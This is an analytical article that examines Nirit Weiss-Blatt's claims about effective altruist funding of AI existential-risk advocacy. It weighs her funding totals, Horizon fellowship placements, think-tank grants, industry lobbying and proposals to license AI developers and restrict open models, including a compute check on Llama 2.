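# Nirit Weiss-Blatt's critique of effective altruist influence on AI policy

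## Who Weiss-Blatt is and how she counts the money

Nirit Weiss-Blatt is a communication researcher who studies how the press and the public talk about technology. She argues that warnings of human extinction from artificial intelligence (AI) spread because a few rich donors paid for them, and that groups that depend on this money push governments towards harsh rules: licences for AI developers, limits on models that anyone can download, and criminal penalties. Most of the donors she means belong to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Many EA donors rank AI among the top causes because they think it poses an existential risk, or "x-risk", meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Weiss-Blatt freely uses "doomer", a hostile label for people who warn of this risk.

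Weiss-Blatt holds a doctorate and is a former visiting research fellow at the University of Southern California. Her book, *The Techlash and Tech Crisis Communication*, is about the "techlash", the turn of press and public opinion against the big technology companies. She writes about AI for Techdirt, a technology policy blog, and in her own newsletter, *AI Panic*, named after her term for media and political alarm about extinction. She argues that this alarm is exaggerated and paid for. In *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (2026), she faulted a new documentary for letting the best-known pessimists speak unchallenged.

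### The argument in steps

The fullest version comes from Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*. Her co-authors work at the R Street Institute and the Abundance Institute, two organisations that favour light regulation of new technology. Put together with her Techdirt articles, the argument runs like this:

1. A few donors pay for hundreds of organisations that work on existential risk from AI.
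2. Those organisations, with eager help from the press, spread fear of extinction.
3. Frightened legislators accept strict rules that they would otherwise reject.
4. The rules therefore express what the donors believe, and not what the public asked for.

Anyone can check published grants to see whether a few donors fund the groups. But grant totals, however large, can't establish that the grants produced the fear or that the fear produced the rules. That would require knowing what legislators would have done without the campaign. The conclusion about public demand, which Weiss-Blatt mostly leaves implied, depends on both the funding claim and these causal claims.

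She also makes her causal claim more strongly in some places than in others. With Thierer and Barkley, she writes that extreme framing "can motivate" policymakers to adopt stringent rules, and the three concede that algorithmic systems can pose real threats. On Techdirt, she claims without qualification that by the end of 2023, x-risk backed by EA "took over" the AI industry, its media coverage and its regulation.

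### From $500 million to $1.6 billion

Weiss-Blatt published her first total in December 2023, in Techdirt's *2023: The Year Of AI Panic*. She wrote that EA organisations had put half a billion dollars into the "AI existential risk" ecosystem since 2014. Her data came from the organisations' websites and two public collections of grant records, OpenBook and Vipul Naik's donation list. Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), which mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The rest came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose biggest donor is Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn; the Future Fund of FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange; and the Long-Term Future Fund. She left out grants for nearer concerns such as jobs, fairness, privacy and disinformation.

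A later summary reached $883 million. In a post on X, which survives in a bookmark collection under the title *Test Information Space*, Weiss-Blatt pointed out that neither this figure nor the earlier one included $665 million held by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the nonprofit behind the March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. She wrote that the real totals were closer to $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. Adding the $665 million gives $1.165 billion and $1.548 billion, so she rounded down.

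By December 2024, in Techdirt's *2024: AI Panic Flooded The Zone*, the total stood at $1.6 billion. An endnote gives two changes: the estimate now includes FLI's $665 million, and the Open Philanthropy figure rises from $735 million to about $780 million, a difference of $45 million. She does not print the addition, but her numbers reproduce it, in millions of dollars:

883 + 45 + 665 = 1,593

If the old $735 million was Open Philanthropy's share of the $883 million, all other funders account for $148 million, and the total breaks down as follows.

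| Component | $ million | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy grants | 780 | 49% |
| Future of Life Institute, one gift | 665 | 42% |
| All other funders | 148 | 9% |
| Total | 1,593 | 100% |

So the arithmetic is fine. The trouble is in what she adds together.

### What the total measures

The FLI money came from a single gift by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. He gave the institute Shiba Inu tokens, a "memecoin" that began as a joke, and FLI converted them to dollars with the help of FTX and its sister firm Alameda Research. The other entries in the count are grants that funders paid out over a decade, whereas this one is money that an organisation received. The figure therefore doesn't measure how much FLI had spent, or on what.

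Buterin's gift makes up two-fifths of the total, but Weiss-Blatt does not name him as a main funder in her December 2024 Techdirt article. The article describes a "top-down movement" that a few EA billionaires fund, "mainly" Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues do include Buterin in their list of leading donors. A year before the article, she had written that Elon Musk provided nearly 90% of FLI's funds. According to the joint paper, which corrects this claim, Musk was the main funder only until 2021.

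The Open Philanthropy figure adds up three of the grantmaker's headings: potential risks from advanced AI, global catastrophic risks, and "capacity building" for global catastrophic risks. Weiss-Blatt treats all three as funding for EA's AI safety groups. But "global catastrophic risks" normally includes pandemics and nuclear war as well, and any grants for those would inflate the AI total.

In their scholarly chapter *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff put Open Philanthropy's grants in the field at $330 million by 2023, less than half of Weiss-Blatt's figure. Much of the gap is probably because her count runs to a later date and covers broader categories. They report that the money paid for training young researchers, conferences, fellowships, and academic and independent research. It also kept older institutes running, such as the Machine Intelligence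 Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known of the pessimists, founded in 2000. Open Philanthropy also granted $30 million to OpenAI, which some people in the movement still resent because they think it sped up the technology they fear. Campos and Schiff say technical research dominated until the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, when a large part of the effort moved to policy.

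So the $1.6 billion is a rough measure of the resources behind a whole field, and lobbying is an unknown share of it. The spending on persuasion that Weiss-Blatt itemises is small by comparison. Open Philanthropy gave about $7.5 million to the YouTube channel Kurzgesagt and $4.3 million to another, Rational Animations. Together these grants make up 1.5% of her Open Philanthropy figure, and Kurzgesagt makes videos on all kinds of science. FLI gave $500,000 to the Center for Humane Technology, the activist Tristan Harris's group, for policy work and "messaging cohesion" on x-risk. Small sums can matter a lot in politics, and the grants that paid for policy fellows and think tanks in Washington may have bought more influence per dollar than anything else in the count. If so, her case depends on those grants, and the $1.6 billion total adds little to it.

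But the evidence supports her claim that the funding is concentrated. Campos and Schiff say the effect of Open Philanthropy's money on the field is hard to overstate, and that it let the grantmaker express its "strategic preferences and ideology" through many channels. They call the movement elite-led and warn that relying on a few wealthy donors leaves it exposed, as the collapse of Bankman-Fried's businesses showed. The concentration had not changed much by 2026, when TNW, a technology news site, reported that AI safety funding still traced back to a handful of companies, through founders' shares, employees' shares or corporate budgets. Some of that money now comes from AI developers, which fits her account less well.

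Weiss-Blatt herself reports exceptions. In a December 2025 article about Stop AI, a small protest group in the San Francisco Bay Area, she noted that the group had no such funding and relied on volunteers. Gladstone AI, whose proposals she counts among the most extreme, wrote its report under a $250,000 contract with the US government.

### The bait-and-switch charge

In Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, Weiss-Blatt argues that EA recruited students and donors by talking about malaria nets and global poverty, then steered the most enthusiastic towards AI. She relies on a dissertation by Mollie Gleiberman of the University of Antwerp, who distinguishes a "public-facing" EA concerned with the poor from a "core" EA concerned with extinction.

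Most of her evidence is old forum posts, and some of it is damning. In 2011 a high-school student remarked that the careers group that became 80,000 Hours talked only about lives saved. A user close to the movement's leadership replied that this was exactly right, and that the group should present itself that way to the public and let "hardcore members" hear about existential risk. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that the other parts of EA mattered only insofar as they raised visibility and drew people into "the actual plot". In 2015 the blogger Scott Alexander, who supports work on AI risk, thought advocates should be "kind of quiet about it" in public. In 2018 the Centre for Effective Altruism, the movement's central organisation, published a diagram of a funnel from a broad audience to a committed core.

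Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker complained that the half-billion dollars in Weiss-Blatt's first count could have saved 100,000 lives from malaria, which works out to $5,000 per life.

Weiss-Blatt concludes that EA's founders planned "from day one" to mislead donors and recruits, but her quotations don't establish this. William MacAskill, one of the founders, observed in 2012 that newcomers tend to arrive worried about poverty or animals, then hear the arguments about existential risk and often find them convincing. That could describe a trick, but it could equally describe people changing their minds. Her collection also includes objections to playing down existential risk. Rob Bensinger of MIRI doubted that malaria nets should be EA's public face, and a 2019 guide for EA organisers recommended mentioning the full range of causes so that nobody would feel baited. These people were also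 arguing on open forums, where it would be hard to keep a plan secret.

The weaker claim, that AI was part of EA from the beginning, is well supported. In *Doing Good in an Age of Big Tech and Declining Democracy* (2026), the philosopher Alice Crary observes that the usual origin story, which starts with Peter Singer's 1972 argument about global poverty, omits EA's roots in AI circles. Yudkowsky posted about "effective altruism" in 2007, four years before MacAskill and Toby Ord gave their movement the name.

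### From alarm to rules

Weiss-Blatt's evidence for the causal steps is mostly that someone says something frightening and a government listens soon afterwards. Max Tegmark of FLI predicted that there would soon be no humans left, then took part in the US Senate's AI Insight Forum. Ian Hogarth, an investor, urged governments in April 2023 to restrict "God-like AI", and two months later the British government put him in charge of its AI taskforce. These cases show access to government, but it is harder to say what that access changed.

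In their joint paper, Weiss-Blatt and her colleagues also cite more than 90 AI bills in American states by the middle of 2023, and nearly 600 by April 2024, with nearly 100 more in Congress. But those totals cover AI bills of every sort, and several of the paper's own examples have nothing to do with extinction. Italy blocked ChatGPT for a month over privacy. Senator Josh Hawley, who proposed a federal licensing scheme, gave privacy, children and foreign adversaries as his reasons. The three authors concede that most governments had yet to act on the x-risk groups' calls.

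Donors were not the only source of alarm. Weiss-Blatt distinguishes the EA groups' "Panic-as-a-Business" from "AI Panic Marketing", in which companies advertise how powerful their products are by describing how dangerous they might become. Newspapers also had an incentive to run alarming stories. A Guardian editor reported that the paper's piece on AI's worst cases drew five times as many readers as its piece on the best cases. Campos and Schiff add the release of ChatGPT, a run of embarrassing chatbot failures, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's resignation from Google. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec interviewed early signatories of FLI's pause letter and found that many were far more worried about present-day problems than about extinction. Weiss-Blatt faults the signers for having "lent their name to the extreme AI doomers". The interviews also suggest that support for slowing AI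 down existed well outside the circle that EA donors funded.

### Sacks and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist advising President Trump on AI and cryptocurrency, cited her work in a post on X about a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex". As Roytburg (2025) reported for Fortune in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, Sacks blamed "propaganda money" from EA donors for Americans' distrust of AI. His evidence was a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents and 39% of Americans thought that AI's benefits outweigh its harms. Because the two countries differ in so many other ways, this gap is very weak evidence that grants affected American opinion.

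In response, an Open Philanthropy spokesperson told Roytburg that the organisation believes technology has greatly improved human life and that AI could speed up science and growth. The spokesperson added that AI also carries unprecedented risks, "a view shared by leaders across the political spectrum", and described the organisation's grants as support for "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on those risks. In the published statement, the spokesperson did not dispute the amounts.

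Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes a popular newsletter on EA, made the more pointed objections. He argued that the vocabulary shared by the hundreds of groups on Weiss-Blatt's map does not show that anyone coordinates them, and that rich people believing a risk is serious is no argument against it. He also said that when most people worry about AI, they worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not what the billionaires talk about.

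On that last point Weiss-Blatt seems closer to Adelstein than to Sacks. In a 2026 issue of *AI PANIC*, listed on Reletter, she reports a study finding that doomsday warnings neither worry nor mobilise the public, and writes that years of extinction narratives failed to resonate. If she is right, the donors' money can hardly explain why Americans distrust AI, and any influence it had on policy must have come through officials and experts. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that donors did focus on elite institutions, spending hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade urging them to take existential risk seriously, which created a pipeline of talent into AI labs, universities, think tanks and the federal government. According to the newspaper, the movement only recently began paying for popular online videos.

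## Policy fellows and think tanks in Washington

Weiss-Blatt often writes that the x-risk movement has power in Washington, but she relies mostly on other reporters for evidence. In December 2023 she cited reporting on an "influence operation" and its effect on President Biden's executive order on AI. In April 2024 she cited two more news stories, one from the Daily Beast and one from Politico. In December 2024 she wrote that members of the movement had "influenced Congress". None of these three Techdirt articles names the Horizon fellowship, the programme at the centre of the most detailed reporting on the subject.

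The first of the two stories she recommended, the Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* (2024), is weak evidence. It mostly lists officials and advisers with links to EA. Paul Christiano, a researcher who puts the odds of AI wiping out humanity at 50/50, was about to take a post at the government's new AI Safety Institute. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had asked guests at a forum for their "p(doom)", or estimate of the probability that AI destroys humanity. A man who co-wrote a report for the State Department denied being an effective altruist, and the Daily Beast pointed to his years of posting on LessWrong, a forum popular in the movement. The story also embeds a post by Weiss-Blatt, so when she recommended it a month later, she was citing an article that had drawn on her.

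In the Politico story *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying*, Bordelon (2024) reported that two nonprofits, the Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety, had registered their first lobbyists in late 2023. Each spent close to $100,000 on lobbying in the last three months of that year. Until then, he wrote, groups worried about extinction had mostly worked through congressional fellowships and think tanks.

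### How a Horizon fellowship works

The Horizon Institute for Public Service is a nonprofit that places technology specialists in government offices and think tanks. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, described the process in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), and Ogar (2026), in *Horizon Fellowship 2027 for Emerging Tech Experts (Funded)*, gives the current terms. It runs as follows:

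1. Horizon screens the applications and chooses the fellows. They need expertise in a field such as AI or biotechnology, but no experience of policy.
2. Horizon trains them part-time for about ten weeks, mostly online, in how the federal government works and how to write for policymakers.
3. Fellows decide which offices to approach. Horizon makes introductions and helps with applications and interviews, and the offices decide whom to take. Nearly every fellow finds a place.
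4. The fellow works full time at the host for one or two years. Horizon pays the salary, and the host directs and supervises the work.

Pay for the 2027 class is $78,000 for junior fellows, $130,000 for ordinary fellows and at least $190,000 for senior ones. Donors fund this pay, so a senator's office gets a specialist at no cost to its own budget, which makes an offer hard to refuse. The donors' money has its clearest effect on selection, because Horizon decides who enters the pool. Horizon has much less formal control over what fellows do after they are placed.

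### What Politico found

Politico's October 2023 investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, remains the most detailed account. In 2022 Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for what became the first Horizon cohort. A year later, more than a dozen AI fellows were working in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, whom Schumer relied on to lead on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed licences for AI developers, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

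Some of the offices' replies suggest the fellows had a more limited role in AI policy. Young's spokesperson said his fellow specialised in biosecurity and had "limited involvement in AI policymaking". An aide at the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, which includes several AI research provisions. Heinrich's office said senior staff always supervised his fellow. But Blumenthal's office would not say whether his fellow was helping with the licensing plan, and Rounds's office did not respond. Photographs from a closed Senate forum on AI that September show at least two Horizon fellows in the room, and Open Philanthropy told applicants on a web page to expect work that included "drafting legislation".

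The think tanks received far more money than the fellows. According to Politico, Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) $55 million before its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. That is more than thirty times the sum for the first Horizon cohort. The RAND Corporation, a large research organisation that advises the government, received $5.5 million in April 2023 for work on risks from advanced AI and $10 million in May for biosecurity. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could spend both grants at his discretion. The Daily Beast later put RAND's total at $25 million. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) received several grants, including one in 2020 for the work of its researcher Paul Scharre, who later argued for licensing advanced AI.

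All three institutions told Politico that donors do not determine their conclusions. RAND cited strict guidelines, CSET claimed "complete and independent discretion" over its research and recommendations, and CNAS said it takes no institutional positions. One would expect these assurances from any think tank, and they could all be true without ruling out donor influence. A donor who wants more work on catastrophic risk can fund researchers who already think the subject is important, without dictating their findings.

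The investigation's closest example of a documented attempt to write policy also involves RAND, which had Open Philanthropy funding. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, emailed a detailed proposal for strict licensing rules to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, and he asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. A RAND spokesperson confirmed the email and said the document "was not yet final". But Alstott was on RAND's staff, so his email is not evidence of how the Horizon fellows spent their time.

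### The ethics objection

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a specific policy interest. He said they also should not draft laws or brief legislators where their backers might gain. He considered it a conflict of interest that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress". David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from.

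Zwetsloot replied that the fellowship is "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and that Horizon neither screens applicants for belief in long-term AI risk nor directs fellows to particular offices. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon refuses money from donors who appear to want specific policy outcomes. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, said his organisation took no active part in screening, training or placing fellows, even while it was incubating the programme.

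The claim about screening needs qualifying. In a document last updated in August 2022, Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". It also praised "ideological diversity" and said that applicants did not need to hold any particular worldview. This reads more like an invitation to sympathisers than a test of belief, though such an invitation can also affect who applies.

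There is a little evidence about who ended up there. In a discussion under *Samin's Shortform* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter warned that many people in the field had not realised that "Horizon people are not x-risk-pilled", meaning not convinced that extinction is the main danger, but added that others had had different experiences with a minority of them. Another commenter was confident that some fellows held the belief and some did not. These comments are gossip, but the commenters would have liked Horizon to be more committed to their cause, so they had little reason to understate its commitment.

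Stretton's charge also differs from Weiss-Blatt's. He calls the funder "the AI industry", and there were financial ties. Moskovitz had invested in the AI company Anthropic, though he pledged to put any returns into philanthropy. Weiss-Blatt complains that the donors want to hold the industry back. Stretton's rule would apply in either case, but it would also cover many other fellowships, since people who pay for experts in a subject usually care what the government does about it. Skaggs's demand for disclosure seems easier to defend because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

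### Horizon's funders and placements since 2023

Disclosure of Horizon's funding is still incomplete. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile compiled from tax filings, records $30.1 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, gave $11.8 million of that total, or 39%. Another $14 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manage giving accounts for other people, so the totals don't identify the original donors.

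Some of Horizon's connections fit poorly with the idea that it is an EA front. Its early supporters included the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund, presumably connected to Joe Lonsdale, the Palantir co-founder who later helped fund the AI industry's election campaign. Cause IQ's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists Michael Kratsios, who became President Trump's science adviser in 2025, as a board member.

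The placements also cross party lines. In November 2025 the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Others had gone to the White House, the Defense and Commerce departments, and the conservative Heritage Foundation. By July 2026, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), placements also included the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, and more than 90% of alumni had moved into full-time policy or government jobs. That last figure probably matters more than any single placement, because a two-year fellow has limited standing in an office, while a former fellow may spend a career there.

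Horizon has since added a second route into government. Its AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which Opportunity Desk advertised in 2026, recruits people with relevant experience to work on AI security in executive branch offices as soon as possible.

### Has anyone shown that a fellow changed a policy?

The Washington Examiner came closer than Politico to connecting fellows with a particular policy. Many effective altruists support limits on selling advanced chips to China. According to Horizon's profiles, one fellow did work "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another studied such controls at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers them. In August 2025, Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer their best products to American customers before foreign ones.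 The newspaper asked his office whether the fellow had helped shape the bill and got no answer.

That silence proves nothing either way. The newspaper acknowledges that national security hawks also favour export controls, so Banks could have wanted the bill without Horizon's influence. A source close to the institute told the paper that fellows disagree about export controls and about EA itself. Some fellows have published essays against heavy regulation of AI. Congress left the measure out of the final defence bill that December.

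Good evidence of influence would be successive drafts of a bill, emails about the changes, or a colleague's account of a clause that the fellow wrote and the senator would not otherwise have wanted. Failing that, a researcher could compare offices that got a fellow with similar offices that tried and failed to get one. Comparing all offices with and without fellows would mislead, because fellows and hosts choose each other, and a senator who already plans to legislate on AI has the most reason to want an AI specialist. Neither Politico nor the Washington Examiner offers either kind of evidence. Their reporting shows that fellows have access and makes influence plausible, since the job includes advising on policy and sometimes drafting it.

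The case is stronger for RAND. Bordelon reported that it played a key role in drafting Biden's executive order of October 2023. According to the Washington Examiner, Matheny told an internal meeting that month that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" expected the following week. As RAND's chief executive, he was best placed to know this, but he also had reasons to overstate its influence. Matheny had worked on technology and national security in Biden's White House before joining RAND, so he might have had the same access without Open Philanthropy's grants.

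The influence did not last, either. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. A month earlier, Weiss-Blatt herself had described a "vibe shift in Washington" on Techdirt and quoted a bipartisan House task force's finding of "limited evidence that open models should be restricted". That finding would be surprising if the network had captured Congress.

### The shortage of technical staff

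Both supporters and critics of the network told Politico that it grew largely because so few staff in Washington understand the technology. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, found that fewer than 1% of new AI doctoral graduates go into public service. Other programmes try to fill the same gap. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) chose six AI fellows for Congress from more than 230 candidates in 2025 (Wood, 2025), and TechCongress sent 16 technology fellows to Capitol Hill in January 2026 (TechCongress, 2026).

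Zwetsloot and Levine both cited these two programmes as precedents. The comparison is fair in terms of how the programmes operate, but they are not entirely separate from Horizon, which has given $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to AAAS, according to Cause IQ.

The shortage explains why offices accept a free specialist, but not why this particular donor pays for one, and Open Philanthropy has never hidden its interest in catastrophic risk. Both accounts can be true, and the shortage should make each fellow more influential, because an office with only one person who understands AI has nobody to check that person's advice. Zwetsloot himself proposes that the government employ such people permanently, partly so that corporate lobbyists don't overpower it.

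### Industry's money

Those lobbyists have much larger budgets. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* put federal lobbying income from AI-related work at almost $130 million in 2025, with Microsoft, Meta and Google spending the most. Lobbyists earned $37.2 million of that in the last quarter, more than 180 times what the two x-risk nonprofits together spent in the same quarter of 2023. The larger figure covers every AI issue, but adjusting for that and for the different years would not close the gap. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counted more than 400 lobbyists working on data centres in 2025, up from 68 in 2022.

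Politico described the effect in a 2024 story, *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*. IBM and Meta led a loose campaign, joined by Nvidia and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and key legislators softened their warnings. Representative Ted Lieu, who had once said he was "freaked out" by advanced AI, said he was unconvinced that Congress had to crack down on it. The same caution applies here as with the Horizon fellows, because Lieu may have changed his mind because of the lobbying or after learning more about the subject.

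In 2025 the contest moved into elections. Leading the Future, a political action committee (a body that raises money to influence elections), collected more than $100 million from the AI industry and its investors. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes a CNBC report that names Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and Lonsdale among the donors. The committee says it wants a single national framework for AI, but Colin McGlynn of the advocacy group Demand Progress told The American Prospect (2026) that its real goal is "to just avoid regulation of any kind".

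Its advertisements are often about other subjects. According to the newsletter *The Influence Machine*, an affiliate spent more than $4.4 million opposing Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who supports AI safety rules. The ads attacked him for having worked at Palantir, which Lonsdale co-founded.

On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, which backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. This donation is hard to fit into a story of EA philanthropists against industry, because Anthropic is a leading AI developer with close personal ties to Open Philanthropy. Andrabi (2026), in *AI Is the New AIPAC*, attacks Anthropic's election spending in the same terms as the rest of the industry's.

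The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), the AI policy publication Transformer judged that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and the pro-safety groups had done well, although AI seemed to decide few races.

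## Proposals to license AI developers and restrict open models

Weiss-Blatt's harshest charge is about what EA groups asked for, which is easier to check than whether a fellowship or donation changed a law. In her Techdirt article on EA recruitment, she wrote that the movement's lobbying goal "includes pervasive surveillance and criminalization of AI development". Her main evidence is a list of six proposals that she published on Techdirt in December 2024.

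Most of the six proposals use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies to a model. This computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. Several proposals also single out open models, whose trained parameters, or "weights", anyone can download, run and modify.

| Proposal | Trigger | What it would do | Kind of rule |
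|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy (CAIP) | 10²⁴ FLOP for testing; dangerous or near-frontier abilities for permits | Require permits, with prison for defying the regulator | Licensing |
| *A Narrow Path* | Work towards superintelligence | Stop it for 20 years | Temporary ban |
| Future of Life Institute (FLI) | 10²⁵ FLOP | Impose "stringent regulation" | Regulation |
| International Center for Future Generations (ICFG) | 10²⁵ FLOP | Prohibit open release | Ban on open release |
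| Gladstone AI | Advanced models not yet proven safe | Require permission; possible jail terms for release | Licensing |
| Center for AI Safety (CAIS) | 10²³ FLOP, model size or a test score | Impose duties that open models could hardly meet | Regulation, close to a ban on open release |

Weiss-Blatt writes that the last four groups "sought to ban currently existing AI models". Her own entry on the Future of Life Institute (FLI) shows that this is wrong about FLI. Its recommendations to the Senate rely heavily on liability. Developers of the most capable systems would pay for harm even if they had been careful, and courts would presume that developers of systems one step below had been negligent unless they could show otherwise. These rules would make it riskier to release an open model, because its developer can't control how other people use it, but they would not forbid the release. FLI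 said its threshold "would apply to fewer than 10 current systems" to argue that the rule was narrow.

Her summary of ICFG is fairer, since the think tank did write that open release at or above 10²⁵ FLOP "should be prohibited". The proposal would have banned one way of distributing such models, but a company could still have offered them through its own website. The threshold did reach the best systems of the time. In *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill*, the law firm Fenwick put the leading models of 2024 at around 10²⁵ FLOP. It also noted that the EU's AI Act uses the same number to identify models that pose "systemic risk", which shows that a rule's threshold reveals little about its severity.

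The passages Weiss-Blatt quotes from Gladstone's plan treat advanced models as "dangerous until proven safe" and suggest that releasing them could lead to "jail time for the individuals responsible". *A Narrow Path* calls for the longest delay, on the grounds that building defences would take at least two decades. It targets superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, so it would not have stopped work on every kind of AI.

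### The Center for AI Policy's bill

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a small lobbying group in Washington, wrote its plan as a full bill, which makes it the easiest of the six to judge. CAIP's *Model Legislation* (2024) describes the bill as covering permits, hardware monitoring, liability reform, a new government office and emergency powers. Weiss-Blatt's description differs more in tone than in content. She writes that the group wanted to "establish a strict licensing regime, clamp down on open-source models" and make developers liable in civil and criminal law.

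Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), in *RTFB*, went through the bill section by section. He is a blogger who takes extinction from AI seriously and who liked much of the bill. As he describes it, a new federal agency would sort AI systems into four tiers:

- Below 10²⁴ FLOP, developers face no restrictions.
- From 10²⁴ FLOP, they register their training plan in advance and test the system every month. If it scores 80% on any of several benchmarks, they stop training and report it.
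- For systems with dangerous abilities, or abilities near the frontier, they need four separate permits: for the hardware, the training, possession of the weights and the deployment.
- For a top tier, which the agency would define within a year, they face stricter conditions still.

The word "criminalization" is accurate for part of this. Anyone who trained a model after the agency refused a permit, knowingly broke a permit's conditions or ignored an emergency order could go to prison for 10 to 25 years. Mowshowitz stresses that prosecutors would have to prove knowledge or intent for most of these crimes. But he also lists a misdemeanour for using or improving a frontier model without a permit, punishable by six months to a year in jail, which could apply to many people outside the large laboratories.

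"Pervasive surveillance" is more of an exaggeration. The agency would track high-performance AI chips, and companies that rent them out would have to know who their customers are. In an emergency, the president could seize model weights or halt frontier AI work. These are strong powers over an industry, but they target chips and large training runs, and most people who use AI would never notice them.

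The bill tells the agency to weigh the benefits of open models as well as their risks and to make no automatic decisions, and it does not explicitly ban them. Mowshowitz thinks this would make no difference in practice. By his count, an open model would completely fail five of the eight tests for deployment, including the developer's ability to trace the system's use and to shut it down. He concludes that an open model in the permit tiers would have to be illegal if the agency took its own criteria seriously. He accepts that result, but it supports Weiss-Blatt's use of the term "clamp down".

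CAIP's director, Green-Lowe, replied to another critic, Neil Chilson, who had called the bill authoritarian in Reason magazine. In *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, Green-Lowe wrote that the bill "explicitly exempts" harmless systems such as weather models, waives application fees for open projects and requires regulators to treat those projects fairly. Mowshowitz, however, describes a fast-track form of under two pages for weather forecasting, which is less than an exemption. The fee waiver also does little for a developer whose application is bound to be refused.

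The bill would not have outlawed models already in use, because it had a clause protecting existing systems. CAIP's earlier proposals were stricter. According to a January 2024 post by the blogger 1a3orn, carried by the newsletter Ben's Bites (2024), its initial rules would have put Meta's open model Llama 2 under a new regulator. CAIP later discussed barring the open release of models trained with more than 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

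### Would the rules have banned Llama 2?

Weiss-Blatt also uses Llama 2 as an example. In a sentence that follows 1a3orn's almost word for word, she writes that CAIS proposed to ban open models above 10²³ FLOP, that Llama 2 used more than this, and that it "thus would have been banned".

The arithmetic is easy to check with a standard rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

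A token is a word or part of a word. The 6 stands for about two operations per parameter to run the model on each token and about four to work out how to adjust it. Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens and released it in three sizes.

| Llama 2 version | Training compute | Compared with 10²³ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 8.4 × 10²² | Below |
| 13 billion parameters | 1.6 × 10²³ | Above |
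| 70 billion parameters | 8.4 × 10²³ | Above |

With that much training text, the threshold is about 8.3 billion parameters. So she is right about the two larger versions but wrong about the smallest, which was also the easiest for people to run on their own computers.

"Banned" is an inference, though a reasonable one. CAIS made the proposal in comments to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Commerce Department. Ben's Bites quotes the passage, which defines "powerful AI systems" by any one of three measures: training compute ("e.g., 10^23" FLOP), size (such as 80 billion parameters), or a score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge (such as 70%). CAIS attached duties to such systems, and 1a3orn concluded that no open model could fulfil them.

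CAIS described 10²³ FLOP as roughly the compute used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. By the same rule of thumb, GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens imply about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, so the proposed threshold was below the compute used for a model that was already three years old.

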